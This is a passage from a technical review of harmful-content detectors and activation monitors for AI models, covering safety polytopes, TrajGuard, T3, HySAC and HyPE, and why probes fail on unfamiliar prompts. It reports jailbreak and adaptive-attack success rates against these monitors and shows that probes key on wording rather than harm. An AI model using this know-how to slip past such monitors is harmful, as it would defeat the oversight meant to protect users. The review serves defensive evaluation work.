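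The gap was larger for some individual categories. On misinformation in Llama, one face was 55.0% accurate and the polytope was 75.5% accurate. But some of the one-face results look like failed training. On animal abuse, one face scored exactly 50% in every run with Ministral, yet 93.5% with the much smaller Qwen2.

Chen and colleagues tested steering against nine attack methods. They trained each polytope on the three that worked best against the model, excluding an adaptive attack that they used only for testing. The table also gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

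| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

The average for Qwen2 combines very different results. The adaptive attack succeeded every time, with or without steering, while the other eight attacks had an average success rate of 0.8% after steering. Ministral often produced incoherent text when steered under attack, so a failed attack did not always mean a sensible refusal.

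Adding faces to the polytope improved steering more than detection. Attack success kept falling until the polytope had about 20 faces in Llama and 30 in the other two models.

Good detection also did not guarantee good steering. In Ministral, an ordinary neural network classified the attack data slightly better than the polytope (92.9% against 90.8%). But with the network used for steering, GCG, an attack that optimises a string of text added to the request, still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 1.9% when the polytope was used. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the polytope's geometry.

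The encoder mattered at least as much in Ministral, where average attack success was 51.5% without it and 1.7% with it. In Qwen2, however, flat faces drawn directly in the activation space worked about as well as those drawn after the encoder.

### Two planes for each category

Uehara and colleagues fitted a separate polytope for each BeaverTails category and asked how many planes each polytope needed. When the planes started in random directions, the best number for Qwen2-1.5B ranged from 5 to 25, and many of the extra planes were near-duplicates.

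They then replaced the encoder with a sparse autoencoder, clustered the unsafe examples by its features, and initialized one plane from each cluster's average. They chose the number of clusters by silhouette score.

On Qwen3.5-9B, this procedure selected two planes for 12 of the 14 categories and three for non-violent unethical behaviour. There was no result for adult content. Accuracy ranged from 94.9% to 99.0%. The table compares the two models on five categories.

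| Category | Qwen3.5-9B, autoencoder | Qwen2-1.5B, autoencoder | Qwen2-1.5B, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and weapons | 2 planes, 99.0% | 5 planes, 94.0% | 10 planes, 94.0% |
| Privacy violation | 2 planes, 98.4% | 2 planes, 92.2% | 5 planes, 94.3% |
| Self-harm | 2 planes, 97.5% | 2 planes, 93.3% | 15 planes, 92.9% |
| Child abuse | 2 planes, 95.7% | 2 planes, 83.3% | 5 planes, 93.1% |
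| Misinformation | 2 planes, 94.9% | 3 planes, 69.4% | 6 planes, 70.9% |

Uehara and colleagues call two planes optimal based on the silhouette score, which measures how well the clusters separate, not how accurate the classifier is. The score also can't select one plane, because it needs at least two clusters. The results therefore do not show that two planes are better than one.

They also don't conflict with the 20 to 30 faces that Chen and colleagues needed, because those faces covered all categories at once. Uehara and colleagues used 36 constraints when they trained a single model for all categories.

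The autoencoder may not be the main reason that two planes are enough. In a separate comparison of layers, two planes with random starting directions averaged 97.2% at the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 97.0% for the autoencoder versions over the 13 categories with results. Two planes may instead be enough because harmful and harmless text is easier to separate in the larger model.

All these accuracies were measured on data from BeaverTails, which was also the source of the training data, and Uehara and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. In a small moderation test with Qwen2-1.5B, adding a polytope raised the share of harmful prompts blocked only from 82.4% to 84.1%, while the share of harmless prompts allowed fell from 96.5% to 89.3%.

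### From planes to cones

If a kind of harm occupies a narrow range of directions, a plane encloses far more space than necessary. Uehara and colleagues therefore also tried cones. With φ̂ for an axis of length 1 and a tip at a = ξφ̂, the score of an encoded activation f is

s = (f − a)·φ̂ − ‖f − a‖ cos α

The activation counts as unsafe if the score s is positive. At an aperture of α = 90°, cos α is 0, so the score becomes φ̂·f − ξ, the score for a half-space.

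For example, if the axis is (1, 0) and ξ = 4, the tip is at (4, 0). The point (6, 3) differs from the tip by (2, 3), which has length 3.61 and makes an angle of 56° with the axis.

| Aperture α | Score of (6, 3) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 2 − 3.61 × 0.71 = −0.55 | Safe |
| 60° | 2 − 3.61 × 0.50 = 0.20 | Unsafe |
| 90° | 2 − 0 = 2 | Unsafe, as for any point with x above 4 |

In early attempts, the aperture often widened to 90° during training, and accuracy could collapse. Uehara and colleagues fixed this by training the axis first, then the aperture, then both together. The resulting cones for child abuse and self-harm had apertures of about 50°, and most others had apertures of 70° to 90°.

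In high dimensions, an 80° cone covers far less of the space than a half-space does, although the researchers describe the wide cones as close to half-spaces. The cone contains only directions whose cosine with the axis is above 0.17. Random directions in 16,384 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.008 in magnitude, so the cone excludes almost all of them, while a half-space includes half. Real activations are not random, so the practical difference may be smaller.

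In the single model for all categories, cones were 95.6% accurate, cylinders 95.0% and flat faces 94.0%. This is weak evidence that harm is cone-shaped, because cylinders also beat flat faces even though 27 of the 36 cylinders had shrunk to a radius of zero. Uehara and colleagues attribute the flat faces' lower accuracy to their directions having unequal lengths, which the other two shapes corrected for.

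### Enclosing typical safe text

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) train a detector, T3, only on safe text. They argue that nobody can list every possible attack, but ordinary requests occupy a fairly concentrated region. T3 uses vectors from three sentence encoders, which are separate models that each turn a text into one vector, so it does not read the chat model's own activations.

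Most safe texts lie in a thin shell around their average, and its centre is nearly empty. Ganguly and colleagues found this pattern in 10,000 safe instructions. A shell like this forms when vectors have many independent entries. If a vector has 1,024 such entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, its distance from the average is almost always close to 32, give or take about 0.7.

T3 measures typicality with balls around individual texts. Each safe reference text has a ball just large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours among the reference texts. Each test prompt has a ball sized the same way, using the other test prompts.

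| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt is inside at least one reference ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | Number of reference balls containing the prompt, divided by k times the number of reference texts |
| Recall | Share of reference texts inside the prompt's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if any reference text is inside the prompt's own ball, otherwise 0 |

The three encoders give 12 numbers per prompt. T3 then fits a standard outlier detector, either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, to the numbers for safe text.

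Suppose k is 1 and the reference texts are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, so their balls have radius 1. A prompt at 1.5 is inside two of the balls, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/4. If the nearest other test prompt is at 2.6, the prompt's own ball has radius 1.1 and contains two reference texts, so recall is 0.5 and coverage is 1. But if the nearest test prompt is at 1.6, the ball has radius 0.1 and contains no reference texts, so recall and coverage are both 0. So the same prompt can look typical or atypical depending on the other prompts in the batch.

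This dependence matters because recall and coverage provide much of T3's accuracy. In one set of tests, with thresholds set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, T3 flagged 21–35% of safe prompts with only precision and density, but at most 1.6% with all four measures. The next table uses the same 95% standard, with the support vector machine.

| Test set | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
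| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.968 | 16.7% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% |

T3 works well on abusive language but poorly on BeaverTails and XSTest, perhaps because many harmful prompts in those sets are worded like ordinary questions. It also fails, with an AUROC of about 0.5, when the safe examples contain a lot of toxic text.

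Some of T3's best results lack a necessary control. It had an AUROC of 0.995 on harmful prompts about programming, but the safe prompts in that test came from general collections, so a detector that recognised only the topic could score just as well. The test should have included harmless programming questions.

### Comparing a state with two reference clusters

Other detectors use reference examples of both classes, as Latent Guard does with its two cluster centres. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to activations while the model writes its answer. Jailbreak prompts often look harmless at first, but the activations move towards the harmful cluster as the model writes.

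For each cluster, Liu and colleagues estimate an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the cluster spreads in each direction. They reduce the activation to a shorter vector z and compute its squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in units of that spread:

d(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

TrajGuard's risk score is the distance to the benign cluster minus the distance to the harmful one, averaged over recent tokens and eight layers. If the average stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, a language model evaluates the text to determine whether to stop the answer.

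Unlike Latent Guard's rule, this one can give a curved boundary, because the clusters can have different spreads. In one dimension, suppose the benign cluster has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the harmful cluster has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. With distance measured in each cluster's standard deviations, a point is closer to the harmful cluster if it is above 1.33 or below −4. At −5, for example, the squared distance is 25 to the benign cluster and 20.25 to the harmful one. Points far enough away in either direction are closer to the wider cluster, so in this example the harmful region surrounds the benign one.

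TrajGuard reduced the average success rate of 12 attacks on Vicuna-7B from 75% to 5%. It relies on a language model to check its alarms. Without this checker, it stopped an additional 18.4% of harmless answers, rather than 1.0%. The checker ran 0.47 times per prompt on safe but sensitive XSTest prompts and 0.06 times on ordinary Alpaca instructions.

### Which set is bounded?

Ganguly and colleagues fit a region around safe text. The detector HyPE also does this, using a ball around safe prompts in hyperbolic space. Uehara and colleagues instead use cones that enclose known harms.

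A boundary around safe text can catch a new kind of harm without any examples of it, but only if the harm looks unusual. It will also flag unusual harmless text, such as a question in a rare dialect or on a specialised subject, because distance from familiar text measures how unfamiliar a text is, not how harmful it is. Developers can add such text to the reference set, but only once they know about it. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on sensitive but harmless prompts, but they took the 3,500 reference prompts from the same benchmark as the test prompts, so the test does not show how T3 handles unfamiliar harmless prompts.

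Boundaries around known harms avoid these false alarms, but a new kind of attack can fall outside every cone and be classified as safe.

Despite its name, the safety polytope may mark off known harms rather than enclose the safe set. Its loss places faces where there are unsafe training examples, so the region may have no boundary in other directions. In the two-face example, the encoder would set the negative values of a new harm at (−3, −3) to zero, and the resulting point, (0, 0), would count as safe. Even without an encoder, enclosing a region in 4,096 dimensions takes at least 4,097 flat faces, far more than the 20 to 30 that Chen and colleagues used.

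Data collection also affects whether the safe or the harmful set looks bounded. Either can look concentrated if the safe text comes from a few instruction datasets or the harmful text from a few categories of red-team questions. To find out which set is bounded, researchers would need broad samples of both, including unusual harmless requests.

### The boundary is not the representation

The number of faces in a fitted polytope depends partly on the encoder. Suppose an activation has one entry, x, and is harmful if x is below −2 or above 2. The safe region then has two faces, at x = −2 and x = 2, but an encoder with the features max(0, x) and max(0, −x) turns them into a single face, where the two features add up to 2. The number of faces also differs from the effective rank of a set of harm directions, since two parallel faces share one direction.

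Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, compared the effects of the feature space and the boundary. They trained a sentence encoder to move harmful texts closer to one another and away from harmless ones. They then tried a linear classifier on the resulting vectors, along with one that found several cluster centres, or prototypes, for each class. The second classifier gave each text the class of its nearest prototype, which allows a boundary with many faces.

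| Test set | Linear classifier | Nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| BeaverTails question-answer pairs | 82.2% | 80.5% |

The choice of classifier changed accuracy by less than two points, while training the encoder improved the prototype method by 9 to 18 points. Giving the linear classifier the distances to harmful clusters as extra inputs made almost no difference. The linear classifier had a slight advantage in the comparison because it had extra labelled examples. The vectors come from a separate encoder, so the comparison does not test a chat model's activations.

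To learn about the model itself, researchers could separately fit one face, several faces and a closed region directly to its activations, with the same training data and no learned encoder. If several faces consistently did better on new data, that would be evidence against a single direction with a threshold. Researchers could then use steering to test whether the model uses the separate faces, for example by checking whether moving an activation back across the fraud face changes the model's answers about fraud but not about weapons.

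## Hyperbolic embeddings trained to separate safe from unsafe content

Researchers can also choose a shape first and then train a model's representations to fit it. Poppi and colleagues did this with the image-text model CLIP. Their version, HySAC (Hyperbolic Safety-Aware CLIP), places safe content near the centre of hyperbolic space and unsafe content farther out. A later detector, HyPE, flags harmful prompts by their distance from that centre. Both do well on their main tests, but those results alone don't show that harmfulness is a hierarchy.

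### Safe scenes and their unsafe versions

HySAC's training data come from ViSU, a dataset introduced in *Safe-CLIP* (2023) by Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, some of whom also worked on HySAC. ViSU has 165,000 quadruplets, each with a safe image, its caption, an unsafe version of the caption and an unsafe image. The safe captions come from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. To get the unsafe captions, the researchers fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe sentences, then trained it to prefer rewrites that were unsafe but close in meaning to the original. Each rewrite added one of 20 kinds of unsafe content, chosen at random, and an image generator produced a matching image.

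Safe-CLIP learns to give an unsafe item nearly the same vector as its safe counterpart, so it ignores the unsafe part. HySAC keeps the two vectors distinct, so it can recognise unsafe content as well as redirect it towards safe content.

### From CLIP to the hyperboloid

HySAC starts from the pretrained CLIP encoders, one for images and one for text. Let v be an encoder's output multiplied by a learned scaling factor. The exponential map places v on the hyperboloid by giving it the spatial coordinates

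x̄ = v · sinh(√κ ‖v‖) / (√κ ‖v‖)

where −κ is the curvature. The map keeps the direction of v, and the hyperbolic distance from the centre to the new point is exactly ‖v‖. At κ = 1, it makes a vector of length 3 more than three times as long, but a vector of length 0.5 only 4% longer, because hyperbolic space is nearly flat close to the centre. The model learns κ during training, starting from 1 and staying between 0.1 and 10.

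The first part of the training loss, the contrastive loss, pulls matching items together and pushes the rest apart. For image i, it is

−log [ exp(−d(image i, caption i)/τ) / (sum of exp(−d(image i, caption k)/τ) over the other captions k) ]

where d is hyperbolic distance and τ is a learned constant. Poppi and colleagues add up four losses of this kind, which match safe images with safe captions, unsafe images with unsafe captions, and each kind of image with the other kind of caption. The last two keep the safe and unsafe versions of a scene close to each other.

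### Cones that put the four versions in order

The second part of the loss uses entailment cones, which open away from the centre. As before, the cone of a general concept q has the half-angle ω(q) = arcsin(0.2 / (√κ ‖q‖)), where ‖q‖ is the length of its spatial coordinates. Let φ be the angle at q between the outward direction and the line to the special case. The loss is

max(0, φ − ω(q))

so it is zero if the special case is inside the cone. For example, suppose that κ = 1 and q is at (0.4, 0), close enough to the centre for flat geometry to be a good approximation. The half-angle is then 30°.

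| Special case | Angle φ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 27° | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 45° | 15° |
| (0.2, 0) | 180° | 150° |

The third point has the largest loss because it is closer to the centre than the general concept.

Poppi and colleagues apply this loss to three pairs in each quadruplet. The safe image has to be inside the cone of the safe caption, the unsafe caption inside the cone of the safe image, and the unsafe image inside the cone of the unsafe caption. Together, these constraints order the embeddings from safe text at the centre to unsafe images farthest out. *Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations* (2023) had already treated captions as more general than pictures in a hyperbolic model called MERU. The second constraint, called the safety-entailment loss, is new.

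Training can also reduce this loss by lowering the curvature κ, without moving any points. If κ falls from 1 to 0.1, the half-angle at (0.4, 0) widens to its maximum of 90°, and the loss for (0.8, 0.4) drops to zero. To fall inside a cone this wide, the special case only has to be farther out along the general concept's direction. Content can therefore end up ordered by distance even if the cones are too wide to represent anything more specific than that order. Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, found that training lowered the curvature in other hyperbolic image-text models. The entailment loss was the main cause in the training runs they examined, although the curvature also fell without it.

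### Finding the safe version of an unsafe query

In the main test, Poppi and colleagues used an unsafe caption to search a mixture of safe and unsafe images. A search succeeded only if the first result was the safe image from the same quadruplet. They also ran the test using unsafe images to search captions. The table shows how often the correct item came first in these tests and in ordinary searches for safe images with safe captions.

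| Model | Unsafe text to safe image | Unsafe image to safe text | Safe text to safe image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.0% | 4.6% | 36.8% |
| Safe-CLIP | 8.0% | 19.1% | 45.9% |
| Safe-CLIP in hyperbolic space | 5.1% | 9.8% | 46.9% |
| HySAC without any entailment loss | 4.1% | 5.5% | 52.3% |
| HySAC without safety-entailment loss | 1.4% | 7.4% | 51.0% |
| Euclidean version of HySAC | 2.1% | 0.0% | 32.8% |
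| HySAC | 30.5% | 42.1% | 49.8% |

The safety-entailment loss accounts for most of the improvement on unsafe searches. Removing it cuts the success rate for unsafe captions from 30.5% to 1.4% and slightly improves safe searches. Hyperbolic space alone is not enough, since moving Safe-CLIP into it made both kinds of unsafe search less successful.

HySAC's result also depends on an extra step before the search, which moves the query towards the centre, to about the distance where safe content lies. Poppi and colleagues describe this step only for HySAC, so the comparison with CLIP and Safe-CLIP combines the effects of the new representation and of moving the query.

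### Distance as a classifier of real images

Distance from the centre can also be used to classify images as safe or unsafe. Poppi and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 16.5% and a false-negative rate of 6.8% for this method on 442 real images. The five other classifiers in the comparison had higher false-negative rates (11.0–35.9%) but lower false-positive rates (0.1–8.3%).

HySAC's rates are probably shares of all 442 images rather than of each class, because the false-negative rate reported at a slightly lower threshold is 0.2%, and a single miss among the 205 unsafe images would be 0.5%. If the rates are shares of the whole set, HySAC flagged about 73 of the 237 safe images, or 31%.

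The results are also very sensitive to the threshold. Lowering it from 0.53 to 0.52 raises the false-positive rate from 16.5% to 43.7%. On a separate set of images containing only nudity, HySAC's accuracy is 89.2% at 0.53 and 99.5% at 0.52. The headline figure is 99.5%, so the two headline results use different thresholds. The choice of images is another weakness. The safe images came from a collection without people, while the unsafe ones showed nudity, violence or firearms, so a detector that only recognised people might also do well.

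### Does the curvature matter?

The supplement to the HySAC paper includes a Euclidean version of the model, which found the safe image for only 2.1% of unsafe captions. This is weak evidence that HySAC needs hyperbolic space, because the Euclidean version's training may have gone badly. That version was also worse than the original CLIP at ordinary safe searches (32.8% against 36.8%), while every other model in the table that Poppi and colleagues trained on ViSU improved on CLIP.

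One likely reason is that Poppi and colleagues used the same settings for both versions. The half-angle of a Euclidean cone is arcsin(0.1 / ‖q‖), which is about 12° for a vector of length 0.5. At the same distance, the hyperbolic half-angle is about 23° if κ is 1, and 90° if κ is 0.1. Narrow cones can greatly reduce performance. HySAC's success rate fell from 30.5% to 7.8% when the width of its cones was halved. Training could have compensated by shortening the Euclidean vectors, but the settings made training harder.

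The Euclidean version also used the standard CLIP contrastive loss instead of one based on distance. The printed formula for its exterior angle measures the angle at the special case instead of at the general concept. This may be only a misprint, but if the code did the same, the loss would not have imposed the intended order.

Fairer comparisons exist for models trained without safety data. In *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*, Chou and Alam (2024) tuned a Euclidean model with an entailment loss separately from its hyperbolic counterpart, MERU. The Euclidean model classified 35.2% of images correctly on the standard ImageNet test, compared with 33.8% for MERU. In both models, captions moved towards the centre and images away from it only when training included the entailment loss. This ordering therefore came from the loss and did not require hyperbolic space.

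In *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026), including Pascal Mettes, one of HySAC's developers, trained four kinds of hyperbolic model, each in two sizes. In all of them, κ fell to its minimum of 0.1 within the first tenth of training. Removing the exponential map from the finished models hardly changed their scores. They then trained a Euclidean version of each model with the same losses and matching cone widths. The Euclidean versions had the higher average in six of eight classification comparisons and seven of eight retrieval comparisons, all by small margins. They also reproduced the hyperbolic models' order of distances from the centre.

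Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from seven published models. The amount by which hyperbolic space stretches distances grows with √κ times a vector's spatial length. The stretching reaches 10% when this product is 0.84, but the largest product they found was 0.37, where the stretching is about 2%. They caution that their results do not rule out hierarchy, because their main test would reliably detect only fairly large effects.

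None of these studies tested HySAC, but its published numbers suggest that it is also nearly flat. At its classification threshold of 0.53, the exponential map stretches a vector by about 5% if κ stayed at 1, and by 0.5% if κ fell to 0.1. The formula for moving queries points towards the lower value. For a target type whose mean distance from the centre is μ, the query moves to the distance

μ + tanh((μ − 0.8)/κ) + 1

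If μ is 0.5, this gives 0.505 at κ = 0.1, which is a sensible target. At κ = 1 it gives 1.21, which would push an unsafe query farther out instead of bringing it in.

### HyPE: a detector with one learned number

Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, built HyPE on HySAC's text encoder, which they left unchanged. HyPE flags a prompt if its distance from the centre exceeds a radius R. The researchers fitted R to the safe captions in ViSU by minimising

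½R² + (1/(nν)) × (sum of max(0, dᵢ − R) over the n captions)

where dᵢ is the distance of caption i from the centre and ν is a constant that they set to 0.0325. The first term favours a small radius, and the second penalises safe captions that fall outside it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the share of safe captions left outside is νR. For a radius of 0.5, that would be 1.6%.

The table compares HyPE with the best of five other detectors on each test set. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful and recall R is the share of harmful prompts that are flagged.

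| Test set | Measure | HyPE | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSU pairs | F1 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| MMA pairs | F1 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| SneakyPrompt pairs | F1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| COCO (safe only) | Accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| I2P subset (harmful only) | Accuracy | 66% | 65% |
| NSFW56k (harmful only) | Accuracy | 99% | 95% |

HyPE's best results are on data similar to its training data. ViSU took its safe captions from COCO, so the 99% accuracy on COCO does not measure how often HyPE flags other kinds of harmless text. On the SneakyPrompt pairs, its precision was 0.68 and its recall 0.93. With equal numbers of safe and harmful prompts, it therefore flagged about 44% of the safe ones. It also missed a third of the 340 sexual and violent prompts in the I2P subset. When attackers prioritized evading HyPE, its recall fell to 0.12, though Maljkovic and colleagues reply that the resulting prompts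 had lost much of their harmful meaning.

HyPS, a companion to HyPE, rewrites the prompts that HyPE flags. It estimates how much each word contributed to HyPE's decision, then deletes the words that contributed most or replaces them with antonyms from a thesaurus. A third option uses a language model to suggest a harmless word if the thesaurus has no suitable antonym. Deleting words made 85% of flagged ViSU prompts pass HyPE, compared with 65% for the language model option, which preserved more of the original meaning. Both rates depend on HyPE's own judgement. In a separate image search with CLIP, the first result was safe for about 49% of the rewritten captions, compared with none of the originals.

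### A ball, in either geometry

HyPE checks only whether a prompt's embedding lies inside a ball around the centre, without using HySAC's cones or any relation between prompts. The exponential map preserves distance from the centre, so this check is equivalent to ‖v‖ ≤ R, where v is the ordinary vector that the encoder produces before the map. Removing the map would leave all of HyPE's decisions unchanged, whatever the curvature. Hyperbolic geometry can therefore contribute to HyPE only through HySAC's training.

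Maljkovic and colleagues motivate using hyperbolic space by comparing HyPE with a detector that fits a region around safe captions in plain CLIP. They report that this detector has a precision of 0.08, a recall of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.66, but that precision and recall would give an F1 of about 0.15, not 0.66. The precision is also impossible on the 5,000 safe-unsafe pairs in the ViSU test set, where a detector that catches 96% of the harmful prompts has a precision of at least 0.49 even if it flags every safe one. If the recall and F1 are right, the precision was about 0.50, and the detector flagged about 95% of the safe prompts.

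Even with corrected numbers, this comparison would not isolate the effect of geometry. HyPE's encoder had been trained on both the safe and unsafe halves of ViSU to put unsafe content farther from the centre, and plain CLIP had not. This training gave HyPE an advantage whichever geometry it used. It is also misleading to describe HyPE as trained only on benign prompts, because that is true only of its radius.

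### An order built into the data and the loss

Before this training, CLIP represents a difference between safe and unsafe content, but not in the order that HySAC imposes. When Maljkovic and colleagues looked at the five nearest neighbours of each prompt in CLIP, 78% were in the same class, safe or unsafe, compared with about 50% by chance. But Poppi and colleagues found that distance from the average embedding did not separate safe from unsafe content in CLIP.

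The same training could impose an order on almost any paired data. Suppose researchers added an umbrella to each of 165,000 scenes and trained CLIP to place each new version inside the cone of the original. Scenes with umbrellas would end up farther from the centre, and moving a query towards the centre would retrieve the version without one. This would show that a model can learn such a hierarchy, but not that it represented umbrellas that way before the training.

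ViSU makes "unsafe" look like a special case of "safe" because its unsafe captions are rewrites of safe ones. In one pair that Maljkovic and colleagues reproduce, the safe caption describes a tiled bathroom with a toilet and sink. The unsafe caption keeps these objects but adds blood and a mother beating her child. It is also much longer, so distance from the centre could partly measure the amount of detail. Researchers could check this by adding harmless details to the safe captions until they are as long as the unsafe ones, then seeing whether they also move outwards.

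HySAC's hierarchy also differs from the earlier tree of harms because it has no point for harm in general. Each unsafe scene sits under its own safe scene, and no entailment loss places two violent scenes under a shared parent. HySAC improved retrieval in all seven categories of unsafe content that Poppi and colleagues tested, with success rates for text queries from 42.5% for violence to 66.5% for self-harm. The method therefore works for several kinds of content, but these results don't measure how those kinds relate to one another.

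### The comparison that is still missing

To separate the effect of geometry from the effect of training, researchers would need to train a Euclidean encoder on the same quadruplets with an equivalent ordering loss. The contrastive loss should use distance in both versions, and the cone widths should match at HySAC's final curvature, as in Byrman and colleagues' experiments. They would tune each version separately and move queries inwards in both. They could then fit a single radius to each encoder and compare the resulting detectors on prompts from other sources.

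A quicker test, which needs no further training, would be to remove the exponential map from the trained HySAC model, move the queries to the same distances and rank the results by Euclidean distance. If the success rate stayed near 30.5%, HySAC would not need curved space to find safe results, although curvature might still have helped during training.

If the Euclidean encoder did as well as HySAC, the benefit would come from the paired data and the ordering loss. If HySAC did better, curvature would have helped it learn an order the researchers chose. Neither result would show how an ordinary model represents harm.

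### What the order adds in use

A detector such as HyPE can only flag a prompt or let it through. HySAC can also find a related safe result, because a vector's direction encodes much of the scene's content and its length encodes safety.

For example, suppose that an unsafe caption is at (0.55, 0), its unsafe image at (0.60, 0) and the safe image of the same scene at (0.45, 0). A search using the caption as the query returns the unsafe image because it is closer. If the query moves inwards to (0.45, 0), it is at the same point as the safe image and 0.15 from the unsafe one. A safe image of a different scene, at the same distance from the centre but 30° away, is 0.23 from the moved query. The search now returns the safe image of the right scene. This example uses flat geometry, so the method needs content to be ordered by distance from the centre but doesn't necessarily need a curved space.

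The same ordering can also be used to retrieve unsafe content. When Poppi and colleagues moved queries outwards, the top result from the mixed collection was the matching unsafe image for 81.1% of unsafe captions, compared with 47.7% for Safe-CLIP. This could help content moderators, but it could also help people looking for harmful material, so Poppi and colleagues planned to release HySAC without this function.

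A model can also redirect unsafe content without a hierarchy. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) criticises methods that train a model to move each unsafe item towards one predetermined safe target, because this disrupts what the model has already learned. It instead redirects unsafe concepts to the closest safe alternative, and recovers up to 8.0% in accuracy on general classification compared with earlier methods. HySAC keeps safe and unsafe content separate, but its training also relies on predetermined pairs.

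It is less clear how well HySAC's redirection works with real images. Poppi and colleagues used unsafe captions to search three collections, each containing 1,000 real unsafe images and 10,000 safe ones. The first result was safe for 96.2% of searches in one collection, 93.9% in another and 80.1% in the third. A randomly chosen image would have been safe about 91% of the time. The researchers also could not test whether the safe results were relevant, because they had no real unsafe images with matching safe alternatives.

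## Monitoring and repair: how each account performs on new inputs

A deployed monitor has to classify requests that differ in wording, length and source from its training data. Probes that score almost perfectly on familiar data often fail on such requests. In most experiments so far, the training data and the way of reading the activations have affected performance more than whether the boundary is flat or curved.

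### Probes that learned the wording

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, using the activation at the prompt's last token. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98% in all seven chat models. They then applied the probes to three other datasets, and the table gives the accuracy for two of the models.

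| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

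Across all seven models, accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly and by 56 to 99 points on the two harmful sets. In the worst result, the Gemma probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged about 10% of the harmless Dolly requests but none of the harmful HarmBench ones, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the failure.

Grammar may be part of the reason. The harmless training prompts were instructions from Alpaca, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would separate these two sets well, but it would classify AdvBench's harmful instructions as harmless.

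To test whether probes rely on wording, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless requests so that they no longer followed the pattern of the original dataset, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly. Only the form of the requests had changed, which is strong evidence that the probes had learned instruction patterns. The probes also flagged 40–80% of safe XSTest prompts such as "How to kill a Python process", which shows that they had learned individual words too.

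A further control, a simple word-count classifier, is less convincing. Its 84–100% accuracy on familiar data shows that words alone can separate the datasets, but not that the probes used those words.

The models could recognise harm that the probes missed. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether a prompt was harmful, they answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each dataset, so the probes' failure isn't evidence that these models lack a harmfulness direction. When the training data has one harmful and one harmless source, every difference between the sources predicts the label, and a probe can learn punctuation or grammar instead of harmfulness. A more flexible boundary doesn't solve this problem. A small neural network trained on Gemma's activations failed on the altered requests about as badly as the linear classifiers.

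### Leaving a whole source out

More varied training data helps, but not enough. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that a model reads.

Ordinary cross-validation trains a probe on some prompts from each source and tests it on other prompts from the same sources. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a probe on all sources but one, tests it on the missing source, and repeats this for each source. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes under both methods.

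| Model | Cross-validation | Source left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The averages combine very different results for different sources. In Llama, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts when AdvBench was held out, but only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts when HarmBench was held out. On one set of prompt injections, it caught 98.9% in Llama and none in the smaller Qwen model.

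Fomin also left out whole categories of attack. When the training data included neither AdvBench nor HarmBench, detection on those two sets fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. If all malicious prompts shared one clear direction, a probe trained on jailbreaks and injections should have caught most of these requests too. However, this is a demanding test of the direction account, because an attempt to extract a password is malicious but not harmful in the same sense as a request for a weapon.

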